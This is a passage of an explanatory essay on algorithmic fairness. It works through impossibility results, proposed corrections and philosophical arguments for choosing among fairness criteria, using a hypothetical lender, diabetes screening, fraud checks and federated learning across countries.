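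The theorem sets a very strict standard, though, because it counts any difference in the data as potential unfairness, even one that nobody would object to, such as one group applying more often on Tuesdays. It shows only that a lender can't rule out every further complaint by passing its tests, not that the lender is mistreating anyone. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that a limited family of criteria can be checked completely, and that a well-chosen list can leave little undetected. On the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after two criteria was too small to measure, but those criteria followed the main patterns of variation in the data and were not the usual comparisons of approval or error rates.

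There is also a proven limit on a popular correction, in which engineers remove information about group membership from the data so that any model built on it will be fair. To guarantee this, the altered data must have the same distribution in both groups, overall and among people with the same outcome. When base rates differ, data that meet this condition cannot predict the outcome at all, so engineers who want a useful model can remove only part of the group information.

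### Accepting small gaps

Most of these theorems apply only to exact equality, which few designers need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values to each differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points. They found that many combinations of these rates were possible when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20.

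They then looked for such combinations in real data on exam results, loans, diabetes and other subjects from Ukraine, Portugal, Taiwan, Bangladesh and the United States. For each outcome and each way of dividing people into groups, they searched for a set of people, of any size, whose selection would satisfy all three criteria within the tolerance. They found one in all but 3 of 32 cases. One exception was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. The criteria were easier to satisfy for American travel times, even though the gap between racial groups was slightly larger, because the base rates were closer to 50%.

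These results are less encouraging than they look. The search used everyone's true outcome, which no lender has in advance, so it shows that an acceptable selection exists but not that anyone could train a model to find it. The results are also consistent with an approximate version of the theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues proved, in which a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. A 10-point gap is fairly close to equal. Bell and colleagues also note that dividing people into smaller groups, such as women in group B, tends to widen the gaps in base rates and makes the criteria harder to meet.

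The lender's base rates are 30 points apart. It could keep all three gaps within 5 points with results like these:

| | Good risks approved | Bad risks approved | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model, A | 480 of 600 | 41 of 400 | 80% | 10% | 92% |
| Better model, B | 255 of 300 | 37 of 700 | 85% | 5% | 87% |
| Fewer loans, A | 180 of 600 | 35 of 400 | 30% | 9% | 84% |
| Fewer loans, B | 105 of 300 | 28 of 700 | 35% | 4% | 79% |

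With the better model, the lender would make about half as many bad loans in group A as it does now, and about a quarter as many in group B. The lender could probably reach the other solution with its present model, because a stricter threshold would exclude many of the bad risks. Bell and colleagues likewise found that selecting fewer people can make the criteria easier to satisfy. But the lender would then refuse 70% of the good risks in group A and 65% in group B, up from 20% in each.

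Another compromise is to keep calibration exact and equalise only one type of error. Pleiss and colleagues show how to do this by withholding information. The lender picks people at random from the group with the lower error and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. Suppose the lender's calibrated score has an error of 0.10, as above, and people who would repay have an average score of 82% in group A and 69% in group B. To bring group A's average down to 69%, the lender would have to replace the scores of 60% of the group with its base rate, which is also 60%. Among people who would not repay, the gap between the groups' average scores would then grow from 13 points to 33.

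Even this is impossible with an error of 0.15, because people in group B who would repay have an average score of 53%, while those in group A would average 60% even if the lender ignored all their records. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method does better, given the best scores available for each group. They call their solution unsatisfactory because few people would accept a doctor or judge who discarded information at random. They suggest that designers choose between calibration and equal error rates.

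### Separate rules for scores and decisions

According to Stewart and colleagues, Reich and Vijaykumar proposed a different way to resolve the conflict in 2020. Reich and Vijaykumar require the score to be calibrated, but they require equal error rates only for the decisions based on it. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not rule this out, because it concerns average scores, and two groups can have different average scores but the same error rates at a particular threshold.

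The lending example shows how it can work. Suppose the lender gives everyone one of four scores, based on how its original model would have decided:

| | Would have been approved | Would have been declined |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 86% | 27% |
| Group B | 63% | 10% |

These are the actual repayment rates of the four sets of people, so the score is calibrated within each group. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 50%, it makes the same decisions as before, so it still approves 80% of good risks and 20% of bad ones in both groups.

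The method assumes that people use the scores only to compare them with the threshold. But a loan officer who sees that an approved applicant from group B has a score of 63% may charge a higher interest rate. The method also leaves the other complaints unresolved, since the lender still approves group B less often and borrowers in that group still default more often. In this example the score also depends on the applicant's group, which American lenders are not allowed to consider if the groups are racial. Finally, a suitable score does not always exist. Reich and Vijaykumar worked out the exact conditions under which one does, according to Penn and Patty's *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026).

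### Outcomes with more than two values

The proofs about calibration and equalised odds assume a yes-or-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin show that both criteria can hold for an outcome that varies by degree, even when prediction is imperfect and the groups differ.

Their example can be restated in terms of lending. Suppose borrowers repay anything from none to all of a loan, with every amount equally common. The lender can tell only whether someone will repay more than half, so it predicts 75% for those who will and 25% for those who won't. Each prediction is right on average. Suppose also that 90% of the people who will repay more than half belong to one group, and 90% of the rest belong to the other. Within each of these two sets of borrowers, group membership is unrelated to the amount repaid.

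The groups then repay 70% and 30% on average. The score is still calibrated, because among people with the same prediction, both groups repay the same amount. It is also balanced, because both groups have the same prediction among people who repay the same amount. However, it is often wrong by up to 25 points.

This depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that once the lender has its prediction, knowing a person's group adds no information about how much they will repay. The second is that once the amount repaid is known, the data used to make the prediction adds no information about the person's group. A postcode or surname would usually violate the second assumption.

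Elzayn and Goldin also identify conditions under which the criteria again cannot all be met. One is that a group's share of borrowers rises or falls steadily with the amount repaid. The other is that average predictions differ by no more than the amounts repaid, so that if two sets of borrowers repay 40% and 60%, their average predictions are at most 20 points apart. The example avoids the impossibility because its predictions jump from 25% to 75% at the halfway mark. Predictions from noisy data usually vary less than the outcomes do, so I don't expect many lenders to avoid it this way.

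The lender would also have to keep measuring the outcome as an amount. If it asked only whether borrowers would repay at least 80%, the outcome would again be yes-or-no with unequal base rates, and the original theorem would apply.

### Behaviour that responds to the rule

All the theorems about unequal base rates treat those rates as fixed. Penn and Patty consider cases where people can change their own outcome and will do so if it is worth their while. They assume that being a good risk has some cost, which varies from person to person, and that it raises the chance of approval from the false positive rate to the true positive rate. If approval is worth $r$, a person makes the effort when

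$$\text{cost} \le r \times (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}).$$

The base rate is then the share of the group whose costs fall below that limit, so it depends partly on the lender's rule.

Penn and Patty prove that equalised odds and predictive parity can both hold in this setting. The designer first equalises the error rates, if necessary by making some decisions at random, and then changes the value of approval for each group until their base rates match. Suppose a loan is worth \$100 to each applicant. With the lender's error rates, people will make the effort if it costs them less than \$60. If 60% of group A but only 30% of group B have costs below \$60, the base rates are those of the original example. If 60% of group B have costs below \$90, the lender can raise that group's base rate to 60% by making its loans worth \$150, perhaps by charging less interest. The two groups would then have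 identical confusion matrices, so demographic parity would hold as well.

Equalising base rates can mean making the same decision worth more to one group than to the other. Penn and Patty show that this is unavoidable when one group's costs are higher throughout. In other cases, giving approval the same value for both groups can produce equal base rates, but sometimes only by discouraging good behaviour, which is a form of levelling down.

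The method assumes that people know how the lender decides and can change their behavior in response. Penn and Patty exclude past criminal history and medical diagnoses for this reason. Similarly, a borrower who loses her job may default however much the loan is worth to her. Cheaper loans for one ethnic group would also be hard to defend under laws against direct discrimination and disparate treatment. The lender could instead reduce the burden of repaying for everyone, for example by letting farmers pay after the harvest, but Penn and Patty point out that such burdens are often harder to observe and change than the terms of a decision.

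## Choosing which criterion takes priority

No correction to the hypothetical lender's model can meet every fairness criterion, so the lender has to decide which criterion it can justify not meeting. Philosophers disagree about this choice, partly because each criterion protects people against something different.

### Calibration and the coin argument

The best-known argument for calibration is a thought experiment in Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Each person randomly receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Someone has to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the label as the score and predict heads if it is above 50%. No method could do better, and this one treats nobody unfairly because of their room.

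Suppose room A has 12 people whose coins land heads 75% of the time and 8 whose coins land heads 12.5% of the time, while room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land in exactly those proportions, half the people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
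| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of heads at each score | equals the score | equals the score |

The method satisfies only calibration. It fails demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that these other criteria can't be requirements of fairness, because a perfectly fair method can violate them, though a gap in error rates may still be evidence that something is wrong. His argument is about predictions, and people can still use a fair prediction to make an unfair decision. The remedy may then be a different threshold for each group or a change in the tax system.

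Miscalibration can lead doctors to screen the wrong patients. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 people in a US health survey. Patients typically benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. A model that ignored race underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. Among people with an estimated risk of 1%, about 1.6% of Asian patients had diabetes, against 0.5% of white patients. Doctors relying on this model would fail to screen nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and would screen about 9% of white patients who could expect to be worse off for it. A model that included race avoided these systematic errors, so calibration may require the group label that the law restricts.

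One of several objections to the coin argument comes from *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022), which points out that anyone can learn a coin's chances by tossing it repeatedly. A lender can't watch one applicant take out the same loan a thousand times, so it relies on other people's records. Viganò and colleagues think relying on those records conflicts with a person's claim to be treated as an individual, and that equal error rates may be needed to make the practice fair. But Hedden has a second version of the example that seems to escape this objection. In it, the people scored by any calibrated algorithm, including one trained on other people's data, are randomly assigned to two rooms. Error rates may again differ between the rooms, although nobody has suffered because of their room.

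A more damaging objection is that the rooms in Hedden's example have no history. He accepts that race and gender, unlike rooms, affect the features a model uses, but he thinks one counterexample is enough for his purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes what David Gray Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts default, so a poor person who would repay has trouble proving it and can be denied a loan even if her score is perfectly calibrated.

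Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, questions the common claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them. In the lending example, the model approves 380 people in group B, of whom 240 (63%) would repay. By the earlier figures, those 240 are 135 men and 105 women. If the 140 who would not repay were 105 men and 35 women, the repayment rate would be 56% for the men and 75% for the women. A score of 63% would then be accurate for the group as a whole but too high for the men and too low for the women.

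A lender can also use calibration to hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose half the applicants in a mostly minority district have a 70% chance of repaying and half have a 10% chance. A bank that looks only at the district gives everyone a score of 40%, which is calibrated, and rejects them all. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen notes that people don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring. He finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

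Calibration is therefore a sensible minimum requirement for a score, because anyone who acts on a miscalibrated score will misjudge people. But calibration doesn't show that the lender has used the information it should have, or that its decisions are fair.

### Equal error rates

One argument for equal error rates is that an applicant who would repay has done nothing to deserve a refusal, so her risk of one shouldn't depend on her group. Penn and Patty add that equal error rates give people in both groups the same incentive to behave well. Suppose the lender approved 20% of bad risks in both groups, but 80% of good risks in group A and only 50% in group B. Becoming a good risk would then raise a person's chance of a loan by 60 percentage points in group A and by 30 in group B.

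Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, objects that the lender doesn't know who would repay. An airline passenger who knows he has no bomb can work out his risk of a false alarm from the false positive rate. Security staff don't know he is innocent, so they have to consider what share of the people they flag are innocent. Hinsch argues that fair procedures depend on what the decision-maker can know, and that equal predictive values are therefore the only formal test of discrimination. He treats gaps in error rates as a question of distributive justice, or how benefits and burdens should be shared.

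Among the people the invented lender declines, 27% in group A would have repaid, compared with 10% in group B. By Hinsch's test, the lender is discriminating against group A, even though it approves that group more often. This surprising result counts against the test, as does the coin example, where the fair method has unequal predictive values.

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to both equal error rates and equal predictive values as fairness criteria. They think a fair lender applies the same risk cutoff to everyone, so the riskiest person it approves is equally risky in each group. Error rates are averages that include people far from the cutoff, so they also depend on how risk is distributed within each group. If one group has mostly clear cases and another has mostly close calls, the same method will make more mistakes in the second group. In the Florida data on COMPAS, a tool that scores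 defendants' risk of reoffending, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. When groups differ in this way, accurate scores and a single threshold would usually produce different false positive rates. To equalise them, a court would have to detain some people who are less dangerous than others it releases.

Equalizing the rates of missed cases can hurt both groups, as in the diabetes example. If doctors screened everyone whose risk of diabetes was above 1.5%, they would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. They could make both rates 0.7% by screening white patients above 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5%, but they would then test some white patients unnecessarily and fail to test some Asian patients who needed it.

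This argument is convincing for screening, where the best threshold for the patient is also the best one for the doctor. It is less convincing for lending, where lenders usually set the threshold according to their own profit. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the best threshold for a bank may not be the best one for society, and that different standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

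A single threshold can also be unfair to a group if the lender has poor information about it. Suppose the lender breaks even on borrowers with a 70% chance of repaying. Its model approves 560 people in group A and 380 in group B, and the lender knows only that their average repayment rates are 86% and 63%. With one threshold, it would lend to all 560 people in group A and none of the 380 in group B. Better records might show that 200 of the 380 have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 180 have a 33% chance, so the lender could lend to the 200. A designer who finds a large gap in error rates should therefore look for missing information about the worse-served group before changing any thresholds.

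Comparing error rates works best when there is no reason to expect the task to be harder for one group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. This gap probably means the developers had too little data from Black speakers. The lender could use the same test on software that matches applicants' selfies to their identity documents.

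### Demographic parity and untrustworthy records

Demographic parity is the only one of these criteria that doesn't rely on the recorded outcome. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that this outcome may come from discriminatory judgments.

Suppose 600 people in each of groups A and B would repay, but biased record-keeping has marked half of those in group B as bad risks. A model that matched the records perfectly would approve 600 people in group A and 300 in group B. It would reject half of the people in group B who would repay, yet it would pass equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration when tested against those records, and only demographic parity would reveal a problem.

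But demographic parity doesn't identify which borrowers to approve instead. To equalise the approval rates, the lender would have to approve another 300 of the 700 people in group B recorded as bad risks. If it had to pick them at random, about 129 would repay and 171 would default. The gap in approval rates is a good reason to repair the record, but it is little help in deciding who should get a loan.

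Sometimes the record is accurate but the facts behind it are unjust. Group B may really repay less often because employers pay its members less. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* notes that equalised odds tends to miss this kind of unfairness, where a protected attribute is the cause of people's qualifications. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argues that most fairness criteria equalise some form of accuracy, and that this isn't enough for equal justice.

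Opponents reply that demographic parity ignores real differences in need or risk. In the diabetes data, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients were above the threshold for screening. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to turn away Asian patients with risks of up to about 2.5% and test white patients with risks as low as 1%. Hedden would rather correct the background injustice directly. He gives the example of a congestion charge that hurts poorer drivers, where it may be best to keep the charge and cut those drivers' income tax. A lender can't cut taxes, but giving people loans they can't afford doesn't make up for low wages either. The case for demographic parity is stronger for job adverts or training places, where being wrongly selected does a person little harm.

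### Priority to the worst-off group

All these criteria compare groups, so a lender can meet any of them by making the better-off groups worse off without helping the others. An alternative is to compare how the worst-off group fares under each policy and choose the policy where it fares best. A milder version, which philosophers call prioritarianism, gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off but still counts gains for everyone else.

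For example, the lender might have to choose between a model that approves 75% of the applicants who would repay in each group and one that approves 90% of them in group A and 80% in group B. If bad loans are equally common under both models, equal opportunity favours the first and priority to the worst-off favours the second. Group B seems to gain nothing from the first model, since fewer of its members who would repay get loans.

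Deciding which group is worse off is difficult. By the earlier count of harms, it is group A if a default does less harm than a wrongful refusal, and group B if it does more. Another problem is that the strict version would accept a large loss for the better-off group in return for a tiny gain for the worse-off one.

A related approach gives equal weight to equal harms, but recognises that the same error can hurt one group more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Robert Long would set different thresholds in such cases. If $m$ is the harm from refusing someone who would repay and $d$ is the harm from a default, the lender should approve anyone whose chance of repaying, $p$, satisfies

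$$p\,m > (1-p)\,d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{d}{m+d}.$$

When the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If refusal does 1.5 times as much harm in group B because no other bank serves its members, the group's threshold falls to 40%. Hinsch likewise argues that average burdens aren't enough to judge by, since a low credit rating hurts a poor person more than it hurts a well-paid professional. A lender could avoid some of the legal problems of group thresholds by asking each applicant about other sources of credit.

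### A procedure for choosing

*Fair equality of chances* can be used to connect these arguments to a particular system. Under this principle, people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment should have the same expected benefit, regardless of group. If actual repayment justifies a loan, the principle leads to equalised odds. If the benefit is a loan that turns out well, and the lender's decision justifies the difference in people's prospects, it leads to predictive parity. The designer can work out which criterion applies by answering four questions.

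1. **Can the recorded outcome be trusted?** If not, the designer should look for a better outcome and compare selection rates in the meantime. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, for example, added blood tests to doctors' diagnoses, because people who rarely see a doctor often have undiagnosed diabetes.
2. **Is selection a benefit or a burden?** This determines which error falls on the person: a wrongful refusal if selection is a benefit, and a wrongful selection if it is a burden.
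3. **Is the resource fixed?** If it isn't, the designer can set one threshold where the expected benefit to a person exceeds the cost. If it is, helping more people in one group means helping fewer in another.
4. **Which error can't be undone?** The designer should give that error the tightest tolerance, even if this makes a less serious gap wider.

Equal shares may reduce the total benefit only slightly. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with \$10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents. People who miss a court date risk arrest, and rides cost more for the Black residents because they lived farther away on average. The most efficient plan got 730 more people to court and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides lowered that number to 710.

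The table applies the questions to three systems.

| | Loan | Welfare-fraud check | Intensive-care bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness of the record | No outcomes for people refused | Fraud appears only where investigators looked | Past survival reflects unequal care |
| Selection is | a benefit | a burden | a benefit |
| Fixed resource? | Partly, by the lender's capital | Yes, by the number of staff | Yes |
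| Error that is hardest to undo | A lost business, or land lost after a default | Stopping an honest family's income | Refusing a bed to someone it would have saved |
| First priority | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates | An accurate estimate of benefit in every group |

Where default can cost a family its land, the lender should instead give priority to limiting approvals of people who can't repay, even if it then refuses more people who can. The current model already satisfies equal opportunity, so a lender that puts that criterion first could keep the model and work on getting better information about group B. Someone who thinks discrimination caused group B's low base rate can reasonably want the lender to do more, while those who think a lender should judge only risk can reasonably object to considering groups at all.

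For the fraud check, the office first needs to correct its fraud records. Suppose 10% of people commit fraud in each of two groups of 1,000, but investigators checked 400 people in one group and 200 in the other. Their records would show 40 cases in the first group and 20 in the second. Checking a random sample of claimants would remove this distortion. The office can then aim to give honest people in both groups the same risk of investigation. Hinsch would instead require that the share of investigated people who are honest be the same in both groups. Amsterdam faced the same choice when it tested a fraud model, as a later section describes.

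Others would prefer to choose everyone to investigate by lot, much as airports screen every passenger's bags. This treats the groups alike, but more honest people would face an investigation. If the lender's table described a fraud check, with "would repay" meaning "has committed fraud", the office would investigate 940 people, of whom 220 were honest. If it drew 940 names at random, about 517 would be honest. (Real fraud rates are much lower than in this table.)

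The office can also make its errors less harmful. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* recounts how a Dutch system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits led to wrongful accusations that devastated families financially. If the office keeps paying people until a human investigator has confirmed fraud, each false positive does less harm, whichever criterion the office chooses.

Who gets the intensive-care bed depends largely on what the hospital predicts. Suppose a patient from group A has a 90% chance of survival with a bed and 70% without, while a patient from group B has a 60% chance with a bed and 20% without. Ranking by chance of survival with a bed favors the first patient, but the bed raises the second patient's chance by twice as much. Requiring equal false negative rates wouldn't resolve this, because the hospital would first have to decide whether a "positive" is someone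 who will survive or someone who needs the bed to survive.

Even with perfect predictions, some people would want to save as many lives as possible, while others would favour the sickest patients or those who are harder to save because of poor earlier care. No fairness criterion can resolve that disagreement. Before adopting any rule, the hospital should count who would gain and who would lose, because *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* identifies cases where constraints meant to increase fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off.

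### Who should choose

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* observes that designers often have discretion over which definition of fairness to adopt because there are so many. Hinsch fears "fairness shopping", in which companies pick whichever measure suits their business and then certify themselves. The draft EU standard requires companies to justify their choice, but not to the people affected.

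Developers can't leave the whole question to politicians. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Lazar and Stone hold that engineers are responsible for the justice of their predictions as well as their accuracy. They also warn engineers against trying to build a just society by technical means. If a model works badly for a disadvantaged group because of past injustice, engineers are responsible for improving it, provided they can do so without unreasonable losses for others. But a wider public should decide how much profit a bank should give up to reduce inequality.

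The company or agency that uses the system knows what happens to the people the system selects, which a developer selling to many countries may not. A regulator has a public mandate and can stop companies from choosing the easiest test, but one rule may not suit both loans and hospital beds. The people affected know best which errors hurt, but they have the weakest legal position. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the EU's AI Act encourages affected groups to take part in assessments of a system's impact on fundamental rights only "where appropriate", and they want communities to have a say in a system's objectives before it launches.

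Members of the public can make such choices when shown the consequences. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans, matched to the census by sex, age and ethnicity, how to share out the rides to court. The most common choice was to give each group rides in proportion to its share of the population. On average, people wanted 55% of the rides to go to Black residents, who were half the population. Only 19% chose the plan that minimised the number of people jailed. Opinions varied widely, though, so following the average would have overruled many people.

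Preferences also seem to depend on what the system is used for. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies in which people preferred loan decisions that took account of each applicant's payback rate. People preferred equal true and false positive rates for predicting child maltreatment, and equal false positive rates for bail decisions. These preferences fit the idea that the choice of criterion should depend on which error does the most harm.

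Lima and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 598 people on hiring and one with 595 on bail. Some participants were told that an algorithm treated similar people alike, others that it favoured historically marginalised groups or historically privileged ones, and the rest were not told whom it favoured. They rated the algorithm's fairness, objectivity and trustworthiness, and how far they supported it. In both experiments people rated equal treatment highest. They rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups above the one that favoured privileged groups for hiring, but rated the two about the same for bail.

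Participants disagreed about the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups. For hiring, liberals rated it about as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives thought it as unfair as favouring the privileged. For bail, opinion divided more clearly by race, and participants from racial minorities rated the algorithm more favourably than white participants did. These differences were statistically significant but small. Telling people that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust did not detectably change their ratings.

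The experiments are a limited guide to choosing a criterion. "Fair" meant only that similar people had the same chance, which doesn't distinguish calibration from equal error rates. The descriptions also didn't specify which groups were marginalised, and participants disagreed about it. All the participants lived in the United States, and two-thirds were white. A lender can't assume that people in India would divide the same way over caste, or Brazilians over race.

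The lender could instead put the choice to a panel in each country and show it the consequences of each criterion in plain numbers. The panel should include past borrowers who defaulted as well as applicants the lender refused, so that it hears about the harm of taking on an unaffordable loan as well as the harm of being denied one.

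## Using one model in many countries

Panels in different countries may choose different criteria, but the lender still has to decide which applicants to compare. It can measure the gap between two groups within each country or across all its applicants, and the two methods can give completely different results.

### When the pooled gap misleads

Suppose the lender works in two equally large countries, each with as many male as female applicants. It approves 60% of men and 40% of women in the first country, and 40% of men and 60% of women in the second. The pooled approval rate is 50% for both sexes, so a worldwide audit would find no gap, even though the high approval rate for women in the second country does not help women in the first.

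The opposite can also happen. In the next example, the lender treats men and women alike in each country, but most of the women live where it approves few people.

| | Women | Men | Approval rate for each sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 900 | 100 | 30% |
| Country Y | 100 | 900 | 70% |
| Approved in both countries | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) | |

The pooled gap of 32 points comes from where people live. Country X has 90% of the women and 10% of the men, and its approval rate is 40 points lower, so the gap is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. A famous case at the University of California, Berkeley, has the same structure. As *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) describes, overall admissions figures suggested bias against women, but closer analysis traced the pattern to differences between departments.

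The lender couldn't close this gap by favouring women within each country. If it still made 300 loans in X and 700 in Y, but gave all 300 in X to women and approved every woman in Y, it would approve 400 women and 600 men. To narrow the gap further, it would have to lend more in X or less in Y, regardless of the applicants' chances of repaying.

### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

Real data usually mix these patterns. *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) separates them using mutual information, which measures how much one fact reveals about another. If men and women have the same approval rate, a decision reveals nothing about the applicant's sex and the disparity is zero. If equal numbers of men and women apply and the lender approves every man and no women, the decision reveals the applicant's sex and the disparity is 1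 bit.

Write $G$ for the group, $D$ for the decision and $C$ for the country. Then

$$\underbrace{I(G;D)}_{\text{pooled}} = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}, \qquad \underbrace{I(G;D \mid C)}_{\text{within-country}} = \text{unique} + \text{masked}.$$

Unique disparity shows up in both the pooled and within-country measurements, as when a lender prefers men everywhere. Redundant disparity is information about a person's sex that the decision and the country both carry. Countries X and Y have only this kind, with 0.075 bits of pooled disparity and none within either country. Masked disparity appears only when the decision and the country are considered together. The lender that favours men in one country and women in the other has 0.029 bits of masked disparity and no pooled disparity. In a mixed case, Hamman and Dutta calculate the unique part as the smallest within-country disparity consistent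 with the pooled approval rates and the numbers of men and women in each country.

No part of the disparity can be negative, which limits what a correction can achieve. Removing all within-country disparity leaves any redundant disparity in the pooled figures, and removing all pooled disparity leaves any masked disparity within countries. Fairness within every country guarantees pooled fairness if each group makes up the same share of applicants in every country, but a lender can't control that. The guarantee also holds if the lender approves the same share of applicants in every country, though it would lose some accuracy by doing so.

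These formulas compare approval rates, so they concern demographic parity. Hamman and Dutta note that the same approach works for equalised odds, by comparing only people with the same outcome. For example, a lender could approve 80% of good risks in Y and 60% in X, with no difference between the sexes in either country. Because most women live in X, the lender would still fail equal opportunity in the pooled data. The measure doesn't show which group is worse off, so an auditor needs the ordinary rates as well.

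### What happens when a company corrects only one gap

The best evidence comes from federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without sending each other their raw data. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treated the 50 US states as separate participants. It trained a model to predict whether people had public health insurance and compared the model's true positive rates for white and non-white people.

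| Correction | Average gap within states | Pooled gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 points | 6.2 points | 77.8% |
| Pooled gap only | 16.3 points | 0.1 points | 76.6% |
| Within-state gaps only | 4.8 points | 2.0 points | 76.5% |
| Both | 4.1 points | 0.1 points | 76.4% |

Correcting only the pooled gap almost eliminated it but increased the average gap within states by more than half. Correcting both reduced accuracy barely more than correcting one. However, the within-state gaps still averaged 4.1 points, well above the target of 1 point, and could be much larger in some states.

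A pooled correction doesn't always do harm. On two other datasets, one of incomes and one of skin images, correcting the pooled gap alone cut the average local gap by more than 40%. The loss of accuracy from reducing the gaps also depended on how unevenly the groups were spread. Duan and colleagues divided the skin images among five participants and reduced both gaps from 30 points to 5. Accuracy fell by 5.5% of its initial value when every participant had the same share of women, and by 8.1% when the shares ranged from 10% to 90%.

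The method keeps the model's prediction in some cases and replaces it at random in others, with probabilities that depend on the person's group and location. A lender using it would need to know each applicant's group and would decide some applications at random. *LoGoFair* (2025) and *FedFACT* (2025) also offer ways to balance pooled fairness, local fairness and accuracy. These methods make it technically possible to pursue both kinds of fairness, but the conflict between them could be sharper across countries than across American states, which share a currency and much of their law.

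A lender that can't make its model fair both within each country and across all countries should generally put within-country fairness first, because applicants compete for loans within a country and the law applies there. It should still investigate any gap in the pooled results. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, a 2025 paper on training models to treat subgroups fairly, points out that a model can be fair to most subgroups and still unfair overall, because results for very small subgroups are unreliable. Dozens of small countries could together produce a gap even if each has too little data to reveal it.

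### Is equality between countries a requirement of fairness?

Suppose the lender treats every group alike within each country but approves 70% of applicants in one country and 30% in another. One view is that this gap raises no question of fairness, because repayment depends on jobs, interest rates and the courts, which a lender doesn't control. Equal approval rates would mean making loans that people can't repay in one country or refusing good borrowers in the other. Laws and views about what lenders owe the public also differ between countries.

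One argument for the opposing view is that few people choose the country they live in. National borders also often follow ethnic or religious lines, so a company that ignores gaps between countries could serve an ethnic group badly wherever that group is the majority. The company also controls some causes of these gaps, such as where it collects data. *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) observes that the standard way of training a shared model often favours participants with larger datasets. *CRAFT* (2026) explains that the others are hurt because an adjustment that reduces the average error can increase the error for a participant whose data call for the opposite change.

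The second view is stronger for accuracy than for approval rates, but it isn't obvious what equal accuracy should mean. *FAIRVAR* (Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt, 2025) tries to make performance as similar as possible for all participants. *CRAFT* treats good average accuracy as a precondition, since equal accuracy does little good if the model works badly for everyone. Some gaps will remain however hard a company tries. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that even a good model trained on representative data may perform better for some groups than for others.

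*Loss Gap Parity* compares each participant's result under the shared model with the best it could have achieved using a local one. For example, a shared model might be wrong about 20% of loan applicants in each of two countries, when the best local model would be wrong about 19% in one and 10% in the other. The error rates are equal, but only the second country has lost much by sharing. This comparison seems fairer, but a lender could pass by neglecting a country. If it collects poor records there, the best local model will also be poor, and the shared one will look good by comparison. A lender should therefore also set a minimum accuracy for every country, and stay out of those where it can't meet it.

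### Moving a score to a country with another base rate

Suppose the lender built its model where 60% of applicants repay and now opens in a country where 30% do. If nothing else has changed, it can correct the scores with a formula given in *Shift Happens* (2021). The formula is simplest in terms of odds, the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting. An applicant with a score of 0.70 has odds of $0.7/0.3 = 2.33$. The lender divides by the odds for the old population and multiplies by the odds for the new one:

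$$2.33 \times \frac{0.3/0.7}{0.6/0.4} = 2.33 \times 0.286 = 0.67.$$

Odds of 0.67 correspond to a probability of $0.67/1.67 = 0.40$. The correction follows from Bayes' theorem, in which a score combines the base rate with the evidence about the individual. The lender can therefore replace the old base rate with the new one without changing the evidence. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the derivation.

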